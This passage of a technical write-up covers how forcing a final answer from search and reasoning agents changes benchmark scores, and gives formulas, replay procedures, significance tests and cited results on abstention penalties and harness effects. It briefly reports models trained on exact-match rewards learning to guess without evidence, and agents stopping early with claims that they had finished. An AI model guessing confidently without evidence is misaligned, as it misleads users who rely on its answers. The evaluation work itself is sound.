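- c is the share of the recovered answers that are right,
- g is the share of all runs in which the agent had already given a wrong answer and gives the right one when asked again,
- h is the share of all runs in which the agent goes from a right answer to a wrong one or to none.

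The formula follows from counting correct runs. Out of n runs, u·n have no answer and add nothing to the old score. The turn obtains answers from u·r·n of them, and u·r·c·n of those answers are right. The other runs already have an answer, so the turn can affect them only by changing it. These changes add g·n correct runs and remove h·n. Dividing by n gives the formula. An abstention can count as either a wrong recovered answer or a failed recovery, because r·c is the same either way.

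In a hypothetical set of 500 runs, 250 are right and 60 have no answer. The harness asks for a final answer in all 500. It gets one from 50 of the 60, and 35 of those are right. Among the runs that already had an answer, 5 go from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. So u is 12%, r is 83%, c is 70%, g is 1% and h is 2%. The recovered answers add 7.0 points, the changed answers subtract a net 1.0, and the score rises from 50.0% to 56.0%.

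Under conditional elicitation, the harness would have kept the existing answers, so g and h would have been zero and the score would have been 57.0%. An evaluator who has replies from all 500 runs can report both scores if both methods would use the same prompt.

The logs contain u, and a parser can measure r, but measuring c requires grading the recovered answers. The agent's accuracy on the questions it answered unaided is a poor substitute for c, since the unanswered questions are usually harder. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B matched the reference answer on 53.84% of the questions it answered, but on only 10.94% of those it had abstained on and was then forced to answer. An agent that runs out of turns has not abstained, so its c could be much higher.

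### A test without tools

Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a final-answer cue in *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget*. Their results supply every term in the formula, though the models had no tools. Two small reasoning models each solved 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with 2,048 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The model had to put its answer in a box, and the program stopped it at the first box with a valid number. In the second condition, if no such box had appeared by token 1,984, the program ended the model's reasoning, wrote "Final answer:" and opened a box for the model to fill. This cue used nine of the remaining 64 tokens, so the model got no extra budget.

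| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the cue | 82 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| No readable answer without the cue | 14 | 12 |
| Readable answers recovered | 14 | 12 |
| Recovered answers that were right | 8 | 7 |
| Right answers lost | 0 | 0 |
| Right with the cue | 90 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

For both models, r was 100%. Of the 26 recovered answers, 11 were wrong, so c was a little under 60%. Without the cue, Qwen had been right on 82 of the 86 problems it answered, or 95%. An evaluator who used that figure for c would have predicted a gain of about 13 points instead of 8.

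The cue also appeared in two Qwen runs that would have produced the right answer without it in their last 64 tokens. Both still ended with the right answer, but the cue could have led them to a wrong one. Conditional elicitation therefore guarantees that g and h are zero only if the harness waits until the run is over before adding the cue.

A better answer extractor might have produced the same gain without any cue. Chang and colleagues tested this by rescoring the runs that had no cue, taking the last number in the text whenever there was no valid boxed answer. Every run then had an answer, but each model gained only one correct answer. The cue evidently did more than expose answers already written in a form this simple extractor could find. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new random seed, the cue added 7 points for Qwen and 10 for the DeepSeek model.

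This is good evidence that asking for an answer can raise a score, but results from two small models doing arithmetic can't show how much it would help a search agent with a hundred turns of history. *MedicalHarness* (2026) is closer to that case in that it tested agents. One of its harness modules reminds the agent once if the answer file is missing at the end. The reminder produced a file only when the model already had an answer, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score rose because the answers it had stated were right. However, the agent needs its tools to write the file, so this doesn't test a tool-free turn.

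No published study appears to have graded several leading agents' runs both with and without a tool-free summary prompt and counted the answers that changed. For most published scores, an outsider can at best calculate a range.

### Bounds when nobody ran the turn

Under conditional elicitation, the product r·c lies between 0 and 1, so

old score ≤ new score ≤ old score + u

In Xia and colleagues' BrowseComp results, Qwen3.5 with FoldAgent scored 54.0% and left 30.4% of runs unanswered, so a final-answer turn would have put its score between 54.0% and 84.4%. The plain agent loop left no runs unanswered, so its score would have stayed at 35.0%, at least 19 points below FoldAgent's.

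The comparison with length-triggered summaries is less certain. That method scored 46.6% and left 38.0% of runs unanswered, so its score after a final-answer turn could be anywhere from 46.6% to 84.6%. This range overlaps almost entirely with FoldAgent's, so either method could lead. If the turn produced correct answers for the same share of unanswered runs under both methods, FoldAgent would stay ahead unless that share exceeded 97%.

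A range of 30 points is too wide to be very useful. If the evaluator knows the recovery rate but not the accuracy, the upper limit falls to the old score plus u·r. The transcripts can narrow the range further. For Tongyi DeepResearch, counting only the unanswered runs with a gold document lowers the upper limit from 90.2% to about 67%. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because the agent can guess correctly without the evidence.

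The bounds work best when few answers are missing. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained under a privacy constraint, on 1,221 multiple-choice questions. The base model got 815 right, and the scoring rule found no answer in 21 of its responses. Counting all 21 as correct raises its score to 836, about 36 below the trained model's average of 872.5. Missing answers therefore can't change which model scores higher, since this comparison already counts all of the base model's as correct and none of the trained model's.

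Under universal elicitation, runs that already gave an answer are asked again, so the score can fall below its old value if h is large or rise above the upper bound if g is large. The no-answer rate can't be used to estimate g or h.

### Replaying saved transcripts

Paired replay replaces the range with a measurement. The evaluator scores each saved run twice, once as it ended and once after a final-answer turn:

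1. Run the agent on every task and save the complete transcripts, including how each run ended and exactly what the model saw in its last call.
2. Grade every run as it stands, and identify the unscorable ones by a rule written in advance.
3. Copy each transcript and run the final-answer turn on the copy with the same model. Leave the original transcript unchanged.
4. Grade the new replies with the same extractor and grader, without revealing to a human or model grader which condition a reply came from.
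5. Put the two grades for each task side by side, and count the tasks that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Keep the runs that had no answer separate from the rest, which gives u, r, c, g and h.

The Harrow Point run would count as wrong in step 2. If the model replied with 1907 in step 3, the run would count among the tasks that went from wrong to right, in the group that had no answer.

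Using the same grader in step 4 matters because changing the grader can create or remove an effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test and confirmed the result they had predicted, using a grader they had chosen beforehand. When they rescored the same saved runs against the true data, the effect disappeared.

The copy can also be made earlier in the run. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) copied the run at each step, asked the copy for an answer and let the original continue undisturbed. The copy could reply that it had no candidate yet. In one example, the answer was available after 8 steps, but the agent took 23 to give it. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy within several steps, while GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving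 gradually. An evaluator could use such copies to see whether an unscorable run never had the answer or had it and later lost it.

### Why rerunning the agent is worse

Running the agent again with the final-answer turn switched on and comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the turn. The second run will follow different searches and open different pages, so results on some tasks will change for reasons unrelated to the turn.

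Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation for coding agents by rerunning them, with nothing changed, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At the median, 13% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Switching to another harness also changed the outcome of 13%, so a single pair of runs could not distinguish a harness effect from chance.

At that rate, 65 of 500 tasks would change between two identical runs. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the two scores would typically differ by up to about 3.2 points. Easier tasks probably change less often, but the noise could still hide a real gain of two or three points.

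Reruns are especially misleading for runs that hit a limit. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that combine clinical evidence, 43 of 160 runs ended without a submitted answer. The researchers took three agents' 42 runs that had stopped at the 40-message cap and reran those tasks with a cap of 80. In 15 of the 42 reruns, the agent finished within 40 messages. Another 20 took more than 40 messages to finish, and 7 hit the new cap. If an evaluator had rerun these tasks with the old cap and a final-answer turn, about a third of the missing answers might have appeared without the agent using that turn.

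Replay avoids this because both grades come from the same search. It also needs only one more model call per run, instead of as many as 100. If the model samples its replies, that last call still adds some randomness, so the evaluator can repeat it several times for each transcript and average the results by task.

Replay can miss effects that begin earlier in a run. If the initial prompt mentions the final request, the agent may search differently. A harness that reserves part of the context window for the request may also stop the search sooner. Testing these effects requires fresh runs, preferably several in each condition.

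### How much the gain could be due to chance

The 500-task example had 35 recovered answers that were right and 5 answers that changed from wrong to right, so 40 tasks improved. Another 10 got worse. Let A be the number of tasks that improved, L the number that got worse and n the number of tasks. Then

gain = (A − L) / n

standard error = √(A + L − (A − L)² / n) / n

The gain is 30/500, or 6.0 points. The standard error is √(50 − 1.8)/500, or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

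This result depends on comparing the two scores task by task. Treating 50.0% and 56.0% as scores from two unrelated sets of 500 tasks would give an interval of −0.2 to 12.2 points, and the gain might look like chance. The paired calculation is more precise because 450 of the tasks had the same outcome both times and so add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

McNemar's test is often reported alongside the interval and uses only the 50 tasks whose results changed. If the turn were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 times. The test is pointless under conditional elicitation, because the turn cannot make an unanswered run worse and an even split is therefore impossible. Only the size of the gain needs to be estimated. In the example, the 35 recovered answers alone give a gain of 7.0 points, with an interval of about 4.8 to 9.2.

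Another way to get the interval is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 500 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and computes the gain. After repeating this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. Pagadala and colleagues used this method when measuring how a wrong answer stated earlier in the conversation affects a model that has the evidence. Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 across 523 questions, a change of −16.1 points with an interval from −19.9 to −12.2. The simple formula gives the same interval to one decimal place. The bootstrap is more useful when each task has several runs, because the evaluator can draw whole tasks and keep their runs together. Keeping them together matters because five runs on each of 100 questions provide less information than single runs on 500 questions.

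As with a rewriter, the net gain can hide many changed answers, so g and h need separate figures under universal elicitation. In the same experiment, Qwen3.5 lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 across 285 questions, so its score didn't change.

Evidence on the size of g and h is indirect. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave a second model, called Jev, roughly the last 1,000 tokens of finished reasoning and compared its answer with the original model's. On 197 difficult science questions, Jev's answer matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's every time. On 198 of Qwen3.7 Plus's answers, Jev's differed three times, correcting one wrong answer and making no right answer wrong. Rereading a finished answer therefore seems fairly safe. Asking the agent itself may be riskier, since a second request can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

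A small test that finds no harm is only weak evidence that the extra step is safe. Chang and colleagues observed no lost answers in 100 problems per model, but calculated that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. That figure is an average over all the problems, and most runs never received the cue, so the rate among runs that did could be higher. Of those runs, only two from Qwen and none from DeepSeek would otherwise have been right, so only two could have lost a correct answer.

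### Whether one model gains more than another

Suppose a second model attempts the same 500 tasks, and the final-answer turn improves 26 of its runs and makes 14 worse. Its gain is 2.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.9. Only the first model's interval, 3.3 to 8.7, excludes zero, but showing that the turn helps the first model more requires a test of the difference between the two gains.

A small adjustment to the bootstrap handles this. For each task, the evaluator records each model's change as +1 if the turn improved the run, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 otherwise. Each draw selects tasks and includes both models' changes for every task selected. The evaluator then subtracts the second model's gain from the first's, and repeats the draw and subtraction 10,000 times.

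The first model's measured gain is 3.6 points larger than the second's. If the two models' scores change on unrelated tasks, the interval for this difference is about −0.1 to 7.3 points, so the evidence that the first model gains more is inconclusive. The interval will be narrower if the same hard tasks tend to leave both models without an answer and the extra turn tends to help both. Drawing the tasks jointly for both models accounts for this overlap.

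The number of tasks limits how small a difference such a test can detect. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Replay can detect smaller differences with the same number of tasks because fewer outcomes change by chance, but comparing two gains requires more tasks than measuring one.

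Forcing a final answer can raise one model's score much more than another's, enough to erase a large lead. *ThinkBit* (2026) compared compressed versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 mathematics problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answers, ThinkBit's own 0.52 GB version scored 39.0% and a standard 0.78 GB version scored 27.8%. When the researchers stopped the reasoning after 16,000 tokens and forced an answer, the scores rose to 41.0% and 41.4%, gains of 2.0 and 13.6 points despite the lower token limit. The original 11-point lead came from ThinkBit's version finishing more often rather than solving more problems.

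### Recovered answers of unknown accuracy

Wang and colleagues used a large-scale version of this method for search agents. Their answer-tag replay recovered answers from about 93% of the runs that had ended without one. The share of such runs differed between search methods. The replay stores the recovered answers separately from the original results, and it runs before a judge grades any answers because the additional answers can change the ranking of the methods.

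The researchers applied the procedure to all runs on their version of BrowseComp-Plus. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions about Wikipedia, they applied it to two baselines that read whole pages but not to their own method, Sieve. Sieve led the best such baseline by 1.6 points on HotpotQA and 3.1 on MuSiQue. If the published scores include the recovered answers, the baselines had help that Sieve lacked, and Sieve's lead may be understated. If they don't, a method that often ran out of steps received no credit for answers it could have given.

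The comparison is also complicated because only the later conditions used a rule, added partway through the project, that prompts the agent for a final answer once a run has filled 90% of its context window. Unlike the replay, this rule can interrupt an agent that was about to answer by itself, so it may lose correct answers as well as gain them.

The description of the recovery procedure doesn't include the accuracy of the recovered answers, so in the formula r is about 0.93 but c is unknown. If a method left 20% of its runs without an answer, recovery could add between 0 and 18.6 points to its score. The answer tag also makes the model answer without reasoning first, which could make c lower than it would be with an ordinary summary prompt. Since the recovered answers are stored separately, grading them as a group would give c without rerunning the agents.

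## When a forced answer is a guess

The accuracy of recovered answers, c, counts correct answers from two kinds of run. In some, the agent had already found the evidence and only needed a prompt to stop and answer. In the Harrow Point run, for example, the town's page was in the transcript. In other runs, the agent had found nothing useful and guessed a year. A correct guess raises c, but it doesn't show how well the agent searches.

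### Where the answer came from

The most direct check is to look in the transcript for a passage that supports the model's reply. A text search is a quick first step, but a search for "1907" would also match a page about a fire that year, and text searches miss answers the model had to work out, such as a count. A person or a second model has to read the passage. Wrong replies are also worth checking, because some are misreadings rather than guesses. A model that answers 1904 with the town's page in view has misread the page, while one that answers 1912 without having found anything about the library is guessing.

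Whether a model answers is a poor substitute for this check. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of search agents that encounter the same false claim on many pages, also deleted the main evidence for some questions. The models it tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often without that evidence.

The second check is a closed-book run, in which the same model gets the same question with no tools and no transcript. If it answers 1907 there as well, it may have known the year from its training. For a correct forced answer, the two checks combine as follows:

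| Support in the transcript | Closed-book answer | Likely source of the forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Wrong | The evidence the agent found |
| Yes | Right | The evidence or memory |
| No | Right | Memory |
| No | Wrong | A lucky guess, or an inference from indirect clues |

The closed-book prompt should require an answer as strictly as the summary prompt does. Otherwise the model may decline to answer the closed-book prompt but guess on the summary prompt, and the difference will look like a result of searching. Several closed-book attempts per question are better than one, because an unsure model may give a different answer each time.

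Finding where the answer first appears in the transcript also helps. If the model gave the answer before any search result mentioned it, the last turn may only be repeating an early hunch. In the passage-reading experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, the passages sometimes lacked the right answer. When they did, models that committed to an answer repeated their own earlier wrong answer 58.6% of the time if it had been hedged and 81.8% of the time if it had sounded confident.

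The third check, stated confidence, is the easiest and the least reliable. In *K-BROWSECOMP*, a web-browsing benchmark about Korea, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with how often they were right. The average gap ranged from 17.7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 77.4 for HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B, so two models that both state 80% confidence can differ widely in accuracy. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring how often each model is right at each level of confidence, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested such a correction on small open models, using the probability that each model gave to its own answer being true. Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions, then used it with a 75% threshold to decide which answers to keep on another set. The result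 was worse than abstaining on every question.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs p points and an abstention scores zero. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q)·p

This is above zero only when q > p/(1 + p). With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The table shows the effect of raising the penalty. Its last column uses the 50 answers recovered in the earlier 500-run example, 35 of which were right.

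| Penalty p | Chance of being right needed | Points from 100 blind guesses among four options | Points from the 50 recovered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 25 | 35 |
| 1/3 | Above 25% | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −50 | 20 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −200 | −10 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −650 | −100 |

The same final-answer turn therefore adds 7 percentage points to the score when wrong answers carry no penalty and subtracts 2 when each wrong answer loses three points. The break-even penalty is c/(1 − c), which here is 35/15, or about 2.3.

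The benefit of blind guessing depends on the question format. If an agent leaves 100 four-option questions unanswered, random guesses will get about 25 right, and usually between 17 and 33. On a 500-question test, 25 correct guesses add 5 percentage points to the score. Guessing usually adds much less on open questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A hundred such guesses would produce 0.27 correct answers on average, and about three times in four they would produce none. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise says that random guessing beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests regardless of the model's knowledge, but that on open questions the model needs at least some relevant knowledge.

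Models usually have some information about the answer when they guess. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Qwen3-8B's forced answers were 10.94% accurate, far better than random dates would be. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, answering at that accuracy is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.12 points.

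### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's birthday example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that if a grader gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice. An abstention always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know", but perhaps less than for a fair answer with factual errors. They also point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. A final-answer turn usually takes place after such a failure.

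Training under this incentive can teach a model to guess. *EchoSpec* describes training Qwen2.5-7B to search, with rewards only for exact matches. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of the questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, it abstained on only 3% to 14% of them across three separate runs. An agent trained this way will probably guess in the final-answer turn even if the prompt is neutral.

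A later experiment shows how much the instruction to guess can matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark, first without further instructions and then with an instruction never to abstain. The last column below shows the results with a one-point penalty.

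| Model | Instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

Without the instruction to answer, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but only because it guessed more. GPT-5-mini moved ahead once both models had to answer. The instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by 61.7 percentage points but raised its accuracy by only 5.8, so the model gained fewer than one correct answer for every ten abstentions removed. Among four larger models, the instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46% but changed the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 by at most one point. None of these models had just finished a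 long search, so the effect on an agent could be larger or smaller.

### Whether every model should have to answer

Some evaluators hold that every model should have to commit to an answer on a benchmark. Every question on a test like BrowseComp has a short, verified answer, so "cannot be determined" is never correct. Models also differ in how readily they abstain, as the passage-reading experiment showed, and a plain accuracy score mixes this caution with ability. The GPT-5-mini result supports this position, because forcing both models to answer removed a lead that came from guessing. That result comes from Kalai and colleagues, who criticise accuracy scores because models are graded on guesses without being told that wrong answers carry no penalty. They accept accuracy as a measure if the prompt states the scoring rule, since a careful model can then guess when the rule favours it and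 abstain otherwise.

The opposing view is that an evaluation should also measure whether an agent declines to answer when it lacks evidence. A person who asks an agent for a date may be worse off with a wrong one than with none. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for measuring well-founded abstention in agents, notes that GAIA grades only the final answer, not whether the agent verified it. It also cites an observation from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that tests of web agents give a zero both for abstaining and for leaking someone's credit card details.

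GPT-5.5's lead over people in *K-BROWSECOMP* depends on the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of 60 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and gave no answer to 10. People with a search engine and 30 minutes per question got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on the other 44. Without a penalty, GPT-5.5 scores 43.3% and people score 15.0%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both score +2. With a three-point penalty, GPT-5.5 scores −46 and people score −12. The tie doesn't show that people are equally good at these searches, because nobody told either side about a penalty and the time limit prevented most of the human answers.

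Some benchmarks already build the penalty into the score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, calculates its main index as

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0, the same as one that is right half the time and wrong half the time. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That is a reasonable default, but no single penalty suits every use, since a wrong year for a library does little damage in a pub quiz but more in a legal document.

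The case for making every model answer seems stronger when comparing how well agents search for answers that are known to exist, at least with open questions, where blind guesses rarely succeed. It is weak for multiple-choice questions, because an agent that found nothing still gets about a quarter of them right by guessing among four options. It also fails if the harness forces answers only from runs that hit a limit. An agent that stopped early and admitted it had found nothing would then score zero, while one that searched aimlessly until its last turn would get to guess.

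The second position is right for deciding whether to trust an agent's answers, but a test of abstention also needs questions on which abstaining is the correct response. A few such questions can change the result. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, two systems scored about 0.10 higher than a third on 90 answerable questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The third system cleanly refused to answer ten unanswerable questions, and adding these to the test put it slightly ahead of both. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

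### Allowing "cannot determine"

The simplest option is to allow "not determined" in the summary prompt, but this can have a much larger effect than an evaluator expects. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to short factual questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the average abstention rate of 12 small open models rose from 4% to 54%. The effect varied widely between models, so a line that looks neutral can favour some over others. OLMo 2 7B went from 1% to 81%, while Phi-4, which Moon tested separately, went from 6% to 18%.

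Stating the penalty as well makes it clear when a model should abstain, but it doesn't ensure that the model can follow the rule. In Moon's test, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate by 0.8 points. The larger models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

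This is a good reason to report abstentions separately, whichever prompt the evaluator uses. The evaluator needs to report only four counts: right, wrong, abstained and no readable reply. Readers can then choose their own penalty p for each wrong answer and subtract p times the number wrong from the number right. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count a hedge such as "I found no opening date, but the town voted for a library in 1904". In *MARO*, one system mostly hedged on unanswerable questions, so it looked either suitably cautious or overconfident, depending on that decision. The language-model judge's own label for abstentions matched human verdicts in only 45 of 80 cases, while a fixed rule matched them in 67.

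It is most informative to report scores both with and without a penalty for wrong answers. With saved transcripts, this takes one more model call per unanswered run. One copy of the transcript gets a prompt that allows "not determined", and another gets a prompt that asks for a best guess and says wrong answers won't be penalised. The penalised score should come from the first copy. Penalising answers that the harness required would punish a model for following instructions, as GPT-5-mini's fall from −4.8 to −54.9 illustrates.

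Suppose the 60 unanswered runs in the 500-run example produce these replies:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No readable reply | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain with a one-point penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not determined" allowed | 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Best guess | 35 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The best-guess prompt turned 15 abstentions into 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which raises accuracy but lowers the score when wrong answers are penalized. The transcripts of those 15 runs are the first place to check whether the agent had any evidence for its answers.

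## Comparing models fairly and reporting the procedure

A final-answer turn can change how models rank because they differ in how often they end a run without an answer. The same rule can add two points to one model's score and eleven to another's.

### One rule, two rankings

Suppose models A and B each attempt 1,000 search questions in the same harness. A gets 600 right and leaves 50 runs (5%) unscorable. B gets 550 right and leaves 300 (30%) unscorable. If unscorable runs count as wrong, A leads 60% to 55%.

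The evaluator then sends the same summary prompt to every run that lacks an answer. Suppose this recovers an answer from 93% of them, as the answer-tag replay by Wang and colleagues did, and 40% of the recovered answers are right. The score formula gives

A: 60 + 5 × 0.93 × 0.40 = 61.9

B: 55 + 30 × 0.93 × 0.40 = 66.2

B now leads by 4.3 points, although neither model has done any more searching and the evaluator has applied one rule to both.

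Either lead would look statistically significant in a results table. Even if the two models' results on each question were unrelated, the 95% interval would be 0.7 to 9.3 points for A's original lead and 0.1 to 8.5 points for B's new one. Adding more questions would not show which model is better, because it would only make both estimates more precise.

B overtakes A whenever the turn produces a right answer in more than 20% of unscorable runs, since 55 + 30x exceeds 60 + 5x when x is above 0.2. The example assumes 37%. Its weakest assumption is that recovered answers are equally accurate for both models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions (40%) when the harness forced it to answer after five useless search results in a row. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 15% to 17% of the time under the same condition. If B's recovered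 answers were 15% accurate and A's 40%, A would stay ahead by 61.9% to 59.2%.

A's original lead also depends on scoring wrong and missing answers the same. A gave 350 wrong answers and B gave 150. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, B leads 40 to 25 before the final-answer turn and 34.5 to 24.1 after it.

### When the rule for stopping changes the order

The closest published evidence of such a reversal comes from other rules about when an agent has to stop, or may stop.

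*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with three attempts per paper and up to 12 hours per attempt. Each agent had to produce working code, which a language-model judge graded against a detailed list of requirements. In the standard setup, an agent could end its run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. The researchers then tested three of the models in a setup that removed the option to stop early and prompted the model to work in small steps.

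| Model | Score when free to stop early (%) | Score when unable to stop early (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

Claude went from leading o1 by 7.8 points to trailing it by 8.3. The standard errors are all below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But the prompts changed along with the stopping rule, and the new prompts probably explain Claude's lower score, since Claude had rarely stopped early before. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that blocking early stops in the standard setup, without the new prompts, could put Claude back ahead, but they did not test this. The stopping rule also gives the agent more time with its tools, which is the opposite of what a final-answer turn does.

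The forced answers in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* are a closer match. The agents had eight actions to answer a question by searching a small set of paragraphs, and the researchers made the search tool fail in several ways. In one condition, once an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except giving an answer. Averaged over five patterns of tool failure and one setting with no failures, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 50.9% to 57.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, which put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead.

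Qwen's original lead over Haiku was only 0.8 points, too small to be meaningful, so the results are weak evidence of a reversal. They are better evidence that the gains differ between models. Haiku gained 9.7 points and Qwen 6.3, while Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 of the questions, gained about 2. Haiku had more to gain because, without the summary prompt, it had answered only one of the 284 questions on which it reached five useless results.

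Telling the agents about the limit also changed which model scored higher. When the prompt allowed answers from memory, Llama-3.1-8B led Qwen2.5-7B by 26.9% to 21.3%. When the prompt also included the budget, a countdown of remaining actions and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong, Qwen led by 32.8% to 31.2%. Qwen's lead is small, but its score rose 11.5 points with these additions, while Llama's rose 4.3.

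### Evidence from whole harnesses

There is much more research on swapping entire harnesses, which differ in their tools, prompts and handling of history as well as in how they end a run.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated what they call inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both use the same tasks. In simplified form,

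reliability = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance between models that appears under both scaffolds, and S is the variance from models doing better in one scaffold than in the other, plus leftover noise. A value near 1 means that the scaffolds produce nearly the same order, and a value near 0 means that the order from one says almost nothing about the order from the other.

The estimated reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-navigation tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from 0.004 to 0.577. With the scaffolds available, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold,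 were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard that correctly identifies the best system can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison in which the ranking of two models depended on the harness. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, with four runs per task, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex harness, but MiniMax led by 62.8% to 32.2% in the OpenCode harness.

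The same study reports a valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally and deliver something the grader can score, whether or not it is correct. This is roughly the opposite of a no-answer rate, and a low completion rate can account for most of a low score. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents must deliver finished files, MiniMax in Codex scored 36.4 out of 100 overall but averaged about 95 in the runs that completed validly, just over a third of the total. A high completion rate does not guarantee a high score. Kimi K2.7 in Codex completed every run validly on ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, but scored 12.0.

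*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) found an even larger swing on 63 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 57.1% to 49.2% in the OpenHands harness and trailed it by 30.2% to 60.3% in PI. Rules for ending a run can affect models very unequally. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and in the paper's logs, 48 of the 55 runs it stopped this way belonged to Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. PI ends a run when a reply reaches its length limit, while a third harness, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. The researchers counted only one run per task and did not match all the settings, so these rules may explain only part of the differences in score.

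Some of these reversals could be chance. Liu and Han found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as a plain rerun, and that no harness led consistently across seven models. Swapping the model changed 26% of outcomes at the median, twice as many as swapping the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks and found gaps between harnesses of 0 to 8 points, most of them indistinguishable from zero.

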